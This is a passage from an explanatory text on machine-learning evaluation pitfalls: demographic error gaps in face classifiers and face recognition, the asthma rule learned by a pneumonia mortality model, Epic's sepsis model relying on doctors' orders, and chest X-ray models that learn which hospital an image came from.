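| Adience | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The way face images are collected can leave some people out. Most large collections start with a face detector, a program that searches many photographs and keeps those in which it finds a face. If the detector tends to miss certain people's faces, those people never enter the benchmark, and later programs can score well on it without handling their faces. IJB-A was built without face detectors for this reason, but it still had only 22 darker-skinned women.

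### A test set of parliamentarians

The new benchmark consists of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Buolamwini and Gebru chose countries that had many women in parliament and populations that were mostly dark-skinned or mostly light-skinned. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type. Three annotators, including the two researchers, labelled gender from names, titles and appearance.

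In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. The table shows the share of each group whose gender the classifiers got wrong.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
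| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for more than 60% of each program's errors. Separate scores for women and for darker-skinned people would have understated the problem, because each would have averaged these women with a group on which the programs were more accurate. The portraits also showed cooperative subjects facing the camera in steady light, so error rates on everyday snapshots may well have been higher.

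### Group averages and small test samples

A program's overall error rate depends on who is in the test. If IBM's program had the same error rate for each group on a benchmark with IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would have been about 5.1% instead of 12.1%. Microsoft's would have been about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

Take a simpler case, with invented numbers. A program is wrong for 1% of the people in a group that makes up 95% of the test, and for 30% of the remaining 5%. Its overall error is

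0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%

As with the pregnant patients earlier, the average error rate is a poor indication of the small group's error rate. It also doesn't show which group has improved. The average would fall to 1.5% if the system stopped making errors on the large group, or if its error rate on the small group fell from 30% to 11%.

Reporting each group separately solves this only if the test has enough people in each. Suppose the test has 1,000 photographs, 50 of them of people in the small group, and the program gets 15 of the 50 wrong. The measured error is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson method because the sample is small, runs from about 19% to 44%. The developers would know that the program does badly on this group, but could not tell whether it fails for one person in five or two in five. With 200 photographs of the group and 60 errors, the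 interval would narrow to between 24% and 37%. These calculations assume that the photographs are independent, so 50 photographs of ten people would give a less precise estimate than photographs of 50 different people.

If a classifier were tested on one picture of each of the 22 darker-skinned women in IJB-A and got seven wrong, the confidence interval for its error rate would be about 16% to 53%. The parliamentary benchmark has about 271 darker-skinned women, so the interval around IBM's 34.7% error rate is narrower, at roughly 29% to 41%. The gap between that error rate and IBM's 0.3% for lighter-skinned men is far too large to be due to chance in sampling.

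### The follow-up audit

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The original three had all released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.72 to 8.3 points overall. For darker-skinned women, Amazon's error rate was 31.37% and Kairos's was 22.50%, similar to the original three companies' rates in 2017.

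This comparison suggests that public criticism pushed the named companies to act. A before-and-after comparison of both groups would be stronger evidence, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these portraits in 2017.

The improvement was also uneven. Face++'s error for darker-skinned women fell from 34.5% to about 4%, but IBM's fell only to about 17%. IBM had reported an error of 3.46% on its own replica of the test, where it counted only the answers its program gave with more than 99% confidence. A customer who needs an answer for every photograph would see an error rate closer to 17%. The companies could also have tuned their programs to portraits of this kind, so the gains may not carry over fully to other pictures.

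### How much was missing data?

Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, because differences in photography between countries could explain the gap in error rates. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, and nearly all the lighter-skinned people came from the Nordic parliaments. The South African portraits had good resolution and the most consistent pose and lighting. The error rates for darker-skinned women there were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, about the same as in the whole benchmark. None of the programs made a mistake on a lighter-skinned South African woman. The benchmark had only about 27 such women, so the true error rate could be as high as 12%, still well below the rates for darker-skinned women.

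The South African result makes it unlikely that differences between parliaments' photographs explain most of the gap. Lighting could still contribute, because the same lighting and camera settings can under-expose darker skin. The researchers note that default camera settings often suit lighter skin better.

The follow-up audit gives stronger evidence on this point. It used the same portraits, with the same lighting, yet Face++ and Microsoft eliminated most of their errors. Poor exposure may have made the task harder, but the pictures must have contained enough information to classify nearly all of these women correctly.

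IBM and Microsoft both emphasised better training data in their announcements, which fits the missing-data explanation. But they did not publish enough detail for anyone to separate the effect of new data from that of a new model or training method.

Another possible change is to move the cut-off at which a program switches from "female" to "male". In 2017 Face++ gave the wrong gender to 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men. Any program that tends to label uncertain cases "male" will produce this pattern, whether the uncertainty comes from a dark picture or from too few similar faces in the training data. Moving the cut-off would shift some errors from women to men, and might reduce the total if the old cut-off suited lighter faces but not darker ones. The companies' customers could not test this, because they could not adjust the cut-off in any of the three services.

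The task was also poorly defined. All three programs sorted everyone into two categories, and none of the companies said whether these referred to gender identity or biological sex. The benchmark's labels record perceived gender. Some disagreements between the programs and the labels could therefore reflect different definitions, but it is hard to see how these could affect a third of darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men.

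Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour itself may matter less than the face shapes or ways of presenting gender that go with it in these countries, if the training data had few examples of them. For instance, a program that had learned to associate women with long hair would make mistakes on women with short hair, whatever the lighting. The fault would then be partly a shortcut and partly a lack of examples, and adding more dark-skinned women with long hair would do little to fix it.

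### Face recognition and its two kinds of error

The 2017 audit tested gender classification, which puts one face into a category. Its results do not carry over directly to face recognition, which compares faces to decide whether they belong to the same person. The main evidence on recognition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests programs that developers submit.

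A face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the program reports a match. A false match links two different people, and a false non-match fails to link two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Programs usually apply the same threshold to everybody, which can produce very different error rates in different groups.

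In 2019, NIST published results from testing nearly 200 facial recognition programs on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* acknowledges that false match rates for people from East Africa were up to 100 times the baseline. It adds that, outside Somalia, nearly all the rates in comparisons between countries were still below 1%.

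A rate below 1% may be acceptable when a phone checks one owner. It matters much more when a program compares a face with a large database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in the database. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between two women and 1 in 10 million between two men, and women never match men. For a woman who is not in the database, the chance of at least one false match is

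1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20,000 ≈ 18%

About 0.8% of searches for a man produce a false alarm, compared with almost one in five searches for a woman, even though women are a minority of the database and the false match rate for them looks tiny.

### What has narrowed since 2019

NIST reports that the leading programs are now very accurate and handle poor-quality images better. It also reports that some developers have reduced the differences between groups, though most developers have not eliminated them. False matches are more common for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, although there are exceptions. False non-match rates differ much less between groups.

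For one recent program, NIST gives a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Each figure comes from comparing people of the same sex, age group and country of birth. The third rate is more than 200 times the first.

Sex and age account for much of that range. *Face Recognition* (Grother, June 2026), a NIST presentation, gives results for the same program among men aged 20 to 35 only. The rates run from about 1 in 40,000 for men born in Russia to 1 in 1,550 for men born in Ghana, a ratio of about 26. (For Polish men, this chart gives about 1 in 24,000 and the earlier chart gives 1 in 16,000. Neither chart includes an explanation for the difference.) Because both charts cover the same program, the later one is not evidence of progress since 2025.

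The difference in false alarm rates between groups depends heavily on the program. In NIST's database searches, one program gave false alarms for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. This was partly because the database had more than three times as many East Asian women to match by mistake. NIST's approximate correction for group size would reduce the ratio to about 60. For what appears to be another program, the false alarm rate in any group was at most three times the rate for Eastern European women, so large differences are avoidable, at least on this database.

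### Training data and photography in recognition errors

The two kinds of recognition error seem to have different main causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend strongly on picture quality. They are more likely when a photo under-exposes dark skin or over-exposes fair skin, or when the camera isn't adjusted for a very tall or short person. More varied training data might help a program handle such pictures, but better photography would address the problem directly.

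False match rates differ between groups even in high-quality portraits, so poor photography can't be the main reason. NIST blames developers for not training on diverse data and for not training their programs to equalise false match rates. Work from 2011 by Phillips and colleagues, cited by Buolamwini and Gebru, supports this explanation. Programs developed in Western countries did better on Western faces, and programs developed in Asia did better on Asian faces. However, a developer's location is only a rough indication of its training data, and NIST cannot inspect the data the companies used.

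Missing data may not explain every difference in error rates. Some faces could be harder to tell apart however many examples a program learns from. Apple warns that Face ID is more likely to make false matches among children under 13, because their distinctive features may not have fully developed. More pictures of children would probably help, but might not make the system as accurate for them as for adults.

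The operator of a recognition system can reduce false matches without knowing what causes them. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches instead of for the average. This increases false non-matches for everyone, which may mean a second attempt at an airport gate or a missed suspect in a police search.

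## Pneumonia and sepsis records shaped by treatment

Hospital records show what happened to patients after doctors treated them, so a model trained on these records learns the effects of the doctors' decisions as well as those of the illness. In the 1990s, models that predicted deaths from pneumonia learned that asthma lowered the risk. More recently, researchers found that a widely used model for predicting sepsis did no better than chance before doctors began to act on their own suspicions.

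### Choosing which pneumonia patients to send home

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Patients with a low risk of death could recover at home, which costs less and is often more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals in 23 states, about 11% of whom had died. Each record had 46 variables, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on a random 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest.

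The main measure was the share of predicted survivors who died. Of the roughly 30% of test patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

One of the methods produced if-then rules that people could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that this method learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real in the records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average.

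The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results. On the 14,199 patients, the networks were ahead by only about 0.02. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it. They also knew ways to repair the networks, such as retraining them without the asthma patients, but rejected them because they couldn't tell what similar rules might be hidden inside. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home.

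Cooper and colleagues' paper doesn't mention the asthma rule, so the story rests on the later account. But Caruana worked on the original project, and his team found the same pattern again in the 14,199 records, so there is little doubt about the correlation. The explanation is less certain, because the later paper gives no death rates for asthma patients with and without intensive care. Doctors may also have admitted people with asthma whose pneumonia was mild, while sending home people without asthma who were just as ill. The asthma patients in hospital would then have been less ill on average than the other patients, and a smaller share would have died even if intensive care made no difference. Under either explanation, the pattern comes from doctors' decisions, not from asthma protecting patients.

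### Why the asthma rule fails once doctors follow it

Suppose that 90% of asthma patients in the records received intensive care and 5% of those died, while the other 10% received ordinary ward care and 20% of those died. (These figures are invented.) If q is the share who received intensive care, then

risk in the records = q × risk with intensive care + (1 − q) × risk with ward care

which comes to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. If 11% of the other patients died, a model that fits the records perfectly will give asthma patients the lower risk. That prediction stays correct as long as doctors go on treating asthma patients in the same way.

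Suppose a hospital uses the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 7%, and that 25% of asthma patients would die if sent home. Deaths per 1,000 asthma patients would rise from 65 to 250, because the hospital would be withholding the treatment that had kept their risk low. Using the model would therefore cause a concept shift.

A held-out test can't reveal the problem, because the same doctors treated the patients in both parts of the data. External validation would probably not reveal it either, although it can expose image models that rely on the habits of one hospital. The records already came from 78 hospitals, and another hospital would presumably also take special care of patients with asthma.

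More records from the same hospitals would only make the estimate more precise, as with the cows and camels. The risk at home would still be 25%. Cooper and colleagues trained neural networks on samples of 100 to 6,000 patients and found little improvement beyond about 3,000. They concluded that more data on the same kind of patients were unlikely to help.

The database had no patients treated at home. The researchers therefore had to assume, as they openly stated, that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. If the later account is right, asthma patients are a dangerous exception to this assumption.

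An ideal dataset would come from a trial that assigned patients to hospital or home at random, but Cooper and colleagues considered this unethical because it would send some severely ill people home. They planned instead to use records of patients from both settings. This would supply some of the missing cases, but doctors tend to send home people who are less ill, so home treatment could look safer than it is. They also proposed randomly choosing which doctors had access to the model and comparing how their patients fared with those of the other doctors. Such a trial would measure what happens when doctors act on the predictions.

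### Reading and editing the model

For their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, on the same pneumonia records. It has the form

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + a few terms for pairs of variables

The log odds are the logarithm of the odds of death, which are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. Adding 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which would raise a 10% risk of death to about 23%. Training fits each f to the data as a curve, so risk can stay flat up to the age of 50 and climb steeply after 66, which a single weight can't express. People can still read the model because they can inspect each term separately as a graph.

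The pneumonia model had 56 terms and an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on the same work, describes the new model as equal in accuracy to the best of the old neural networks. On these records, the researchers got a model they could read without giving up accuracy.

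The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risks, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these two conditions also got earlier or more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating before changing the term for either condition.

An expert can correct the asthma term by setting it to zero or by redrawing the graph so that asthma raises the risk. Zero may not be enough, because asthma would then have no effect on the predicted risk. The right value for patients at home must come from medical knowledge, since the records don't contain it. The corrected model would probably score slightly worse on held-out records, as the hail model with the true probabilities did.

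Deleting the asthma column and retraining might not remove the rule. The records also include a count of how many of ten listed diseases each patient has, and asthma is one of the ten. Subtracting the other nine from the count leaves asthma, so a retrained model could in principle recover the deleted column exactly.

Reading the graphs is practical with 56 terms. It is much harder with the team's second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days and had more than 4,000 terms. For that model, the researchers showed only the most important terms for three patients. The method also depends on someone recognising that a graph is medically implausible.

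Doctors' judgement also shaped other parts of the pneumonia records. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function, probably because doctors order it less often for people who look healthy. The inputs were the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, some of which would not be available when a doctor decides whether to admit the patient.

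### Epic's sepsis model

Timing matters even more in predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response by the body to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the condition is obvious. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US maker of patient-record software, released a model that repeatedly gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. The model was a logistic regression built on data from three health organisations, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

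Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the Epic Sepsis Model's scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

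Part of the disagreement was about how to label the onset of sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The definition matters because a prediction made after sepsis has begun is easier to get right and less useful.

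### Predictions made before treatment

Doctors often act before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, by ordering antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture to look for infection, or a test for lactate, which can rise in severe illness. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and found that in 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. They scored Epic's model three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

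| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so before the first order, the model's alerts found sepsis about as often as choosing patients at random would have.

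The researchers suspect that the model relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Its inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor who prescribed them for suspected sepsis could raise the score and then receive a warning about sepsis. But an earlier cut-off also leaves any model with less information. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. More than half of the fall for Epic's model may therefore come from having less information or from the greater difficulty of predicting earlier. The remaining 0.06 is consistent with the model relying on orders, but it is a much smaller effect than the drop from 0.87 to 0.47 suggests.

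The scoring method may also explain how an AUC could fall below chance. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, enough time for about 15 scores at one every 20 minutes. A typical stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours, enough for about 258 scores, and so had many more chances to produce a high one. The simple model was scored the same way, so the comparison between the two models is more reliable than either AUC alone.

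Formal sepsis criteria may be a poor target for an early warning. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a common definition of sepsis. A model that predicts this label an hour ahead would be scored as correct, even though its warning would come about six hours after the clinicians' average recommendation.

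### The second version of the model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write that the new version addressed earlier concerns about the method. They list the first version's use of antibiotics as a predictor among the possible reasons for its poor results.

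The researchers tested the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria. The range was 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 at each site, which is good evidence that the new version can rank patients without waiting for doctors to act. It also beat the original version at every site. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the criteria.

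The labels still depend on doctors' decisions, though. In this study, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if staff had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. A case of sepsis that nobody suspected would be labeled as no sepsis. Staff also saw the new version's alerts during the study, while the old version ran silently. An alert could have prompted the culture and antibiotics that the label requires, making the new version look better. It could also have prompted treatment early enough to prevent organ damage, so that a correct warning looked like a false alarm. The rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at all four sites, so there is no sign that either effect was large.

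Although the AUC was high, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis when the cut-off was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The score needed to catch that 60% ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't simply copy another's cut-off. Staff would have to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours.

In a June 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues evaluated the new version on 31,951 stays. Its AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. The first method treats a patient whose score was high once and low 99 times the same as one whose score was always high. A nurse looking at the current score doesn't know whether it will be the patient's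 highest, so the second figure is closer to the performance she can rely on.

More than 100 organisations still used the original version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one, according to Epic figures cited by Wong and colleagues.

Checking the timing of predictions would not have exposed the asthma rule, because doctors usually know a patient has asthma before they decide on treatment. Reading the weights of Epic's original model might not have exposed its weakness either. A doctor who saw that antibiotics raised the score would have found this reasonable, since people on antibiotics are more likely to have an infection. To see the problem, the doctor would also have had to ask whether the prescription came before or after someone suspected sepsis.

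## Chest X-ray models that recognise the hospital

A neural network trained to find pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals can learn to recognise the hospital as well as the disease. If pneumonia is much more common at one hospital than another, recognising the hospital raises the network's score on held-out images from those hospitals, but not on images from elsewhere. A 2018 study of three American hospital systems showed this. Researchers have since found related shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors and in models that pick up a patient's age, sex or race.

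### Scores inside and outside the training hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays, of which 112,120 came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

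Part of this difference was probably real. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. Labelling also contributed. All the labels came from radiologists' reports, but the program that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

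The researchers copied the design of CheXNet, a pneumonia detector from 2017. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for external validation. The table shows each network's AUC on images it was not trained on.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
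| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The two networks trained on images from a single hospital each did significantly worse at the other hospital. They also scored slightly lower in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained, but that could be chance, because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

The score of the network trained on both hospitals fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but 0.815 was still the best Indiana score of the three networks, and higher than the same network's score within NIH or within Mount Sinai. The 0.931 was misleading, because pooling the data had barely changed how well the network could tell sick from healthy patients inside either hospital.

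The Indiana result was still poor for practical use. The researchers set the cut-off so that the network would detect at least 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. It detected 38 of the 39 cases but also flagged about 2,900 people without pneumonia, so only 1.3% of those it flagged had the disease.

### Why unequal disease rates make the hospital a useful cue

Zech and colleagues also scored a rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Its AUC was 0.861. The reason is easy to work out. Let a be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of the other images that come from NIH. Pick one image of each kind at random. The rule ranks them correctly if the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and it gives a tie, which counts as half, if both are from the same hospital. So

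AUC = ab + ½ × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b)/2

In the whole collection a is about 91% and b about 80%, which gives 0.86.

The same reasoning explains the joint AUC of 0.931. In about three-quarters of the pairs used to calculate it, the two images come from different hospitals. The scores in the table imply that the network trained on both hospitals ranked about 98% of those pairs correctly, compared with about 89% for the network trained at Mount Sinai and 79% for the one trained at NIH. Those two could not have learned that the hospitals differ in disease rates, because each was trained at only one, so they probably did well because the Mount Sinai patients looked more ill. For example, 46% of the Mount Sinai images had a label for fluid around the lungs, compared with 12% at NIH. Recognising the hospital therefore probably explains only part of the high joint score.

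If a model will only be used at these two hospitals, knowing which one a patient attends helps it predict pneumonia. Pneumonia is present in 34.2% of cases at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, so the odds are more than 40 times higher at Mount Sinai. Suppose a faint shadow on the lung multiplies the odds by five. The chance of pneumonia is then about 72% for a Mount Sinai patient with the shadow and 6% for an NIH patient with the same shadow. A network that gives both patients the same score is ignoring useful information.

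In Indiana, however, the network can rely only on which of the two training hospitals' images a new X-ray resembles. If a healthy patient's X-ray looks like one from Mount Sinai and a sick patient's looks like one from NIH, the network may rank the healthy patient as more likely to be sick.

### Changing only the disease rates

The three hospital systems differ in many ways, so the scores above can't show that the disease rates were the cause. Zech and colleagues therefore built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. Exactly 5% of each set had pneumonia, but they varied how those cases were split between the hospitals. The table's third column is the AUC of a rule that uses only the hospital, calculated with the formula above.

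| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on held-out images from the same hospitals. This held whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so the cause can't simply be that Mount Sinai's patients looked more ill. When the hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the networks scored almost the same in Indiana as on the held-out images.

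The evidence that unequal rates harmed the networks' performance in Indiana is weaker. The Indiana scores fall as the imbalance grows, but with only 39 cases, each score is uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction. The experiment does firmly establish that the gain at the training hospitals did not carry over to Indiana.

Equalising the rates is also a practical remedy, since it needs no new images and no knowledge of how the network tells the hospitals apart. However, it means discarding many images when the natural rates are as far apart as 34% and 1%, and it removes the cue only for sources that developers have recorded.

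### Testing whether a model can identify the source

A model can only use the hospital as a shortcut if it can detect from an image where the image was taken. To test whether this was possible, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify each image's source. On held-out images, it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

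One clue was the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, since hospitals use different tokens. Cropping the corners would probably not have removed all the clues. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. This may overstate how widely the clues were spread, because the network's prediction for one region can draw on neighbouring parts of the image. Differences in scanner settings, image processing or file compression could all leave such clues.

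Restricting a model to one hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, another network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8%. The researchers then inspected the images by hand and found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers. The hospital's archive also stored the emergency images with the colours reversed, so that air appeared white. The researchers hadn't noticed this before they saw how well the network did.

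The test is easy to run because it needs only a record of where each image came from. A high score means that a shortcut is available, and the disease rates at each source show how much it could help a model predict disease. But this doesn't prove that the disease model uses the shortcut. To test that, researchers have to change the link between source and disease, as in the experiment with five sets of patients.

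Some misleading cues would pass this test and external validation because they occur in every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network that learned to detect the tube might score well at every hospital but miss patients who have not yet been treated, as with the sepsis model that relied on doctors' orders.

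### COVID-19 images from one source and healthy lungs from another

The hospital becomes a perfect cue when every positive case comes from one source and every negative case from another. Both a and b in the formula are then 1, so a model that recognises only the source has an AUC of 1. Some datasets behind early COVID-19 detectors came close to this because they combined new collections of COVID-19 images with existing images of other patients. In 2020, scientists built thousands of systems to detect COVID-19 on X-rays and CT scans, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

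DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what COVID-19 detectors had learned. They used explanation methods, which estimate which parts of an image influence a prediction, and generative networks, which can alter an image to show what would change the prediction. According to the summary of their results in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, many systems with high scores used unwanted shortcuts. The detectors also did worse on X-rays from outside sources.

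Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI* reports that the cues included text markers on the images and the position of the patient. The text markers have nothing to do with the disease. Position could partly indicate how ill the patient is, because staff may X-ray a very ill patient in bed rather than standing. But it would be a poor guide to whether the illness is COVID-19, and it would also depend on each hospital's routine.

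A later paper, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, tested the datasets themselves using networks called shortcut detectives, each of which checks one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If a detective separates the COVID-19 images from the rest with an AUC significantly different from 0.5, a model trained on that dataset could use the same property as a shortcut. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, the first open dataset of this kind from computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

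All four datasets contain COVID-19 patients, so the disease is unlikely to explain the differences in COVIDx. The results that showed no problem are less conclusive, because a test for sharpness would not detect a text marker. Still, this kind of test can be more informative than checking whether a network can identify the hospital, because it measures the link between a particular cue and the label.

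### Predicting diet from knee X-rays

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) describe a deliberately absurd experiment. They trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans and whether they avoided beer, and the networks did better than guessing. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a critique of the language people use about AI, describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate.

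The X-rays probably reveal other facts about the patient that are linked to diet, rather than any effect of beans on the knee. In a made-up example, two clinics each took half of the X-rays, and 65% of patients avoid refried beans at one clinic and 35% at the other. A network that recognised the clinic could then predict whether a patient avoids refried beans with 65% accuracy. Sex could similarly help a network predict beer drinking, because men's and women's knees differ in size and the two groups may drink different amounts. The clinic or the patient's sex would then be a confounder.

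Such confounders are difficult to remove. ZME Science reports that the networks still detected these patterns after extensive processing to make the images more uniform, and that several factors may be linked. A network trained on data balanced by clinic might still use age or sex.

The experiment shows why a score above chance on held-out images is not enough to support a claim that X-rays reveal something doctors had not known they could. Before concluding that the relevant part of the body contains the information, researchers would have to rule out that the network recognised the clinic, the machine or the type of patient.

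But the predictions may still have had some value at the clinics that supplied the data, where the same links would presumably hold. A network trained to detect arthritis in the same knees might also rely on different cues, since arthritis does leave visible signs. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* goes too far in arguing that the task should have been impossible if the model had any real understanding. A person who could guess someone's age and sex from a knee, and who knew something about drinking habits, would also do better than chance at guessing who avoids beer.

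### Correcting for age, sex and race

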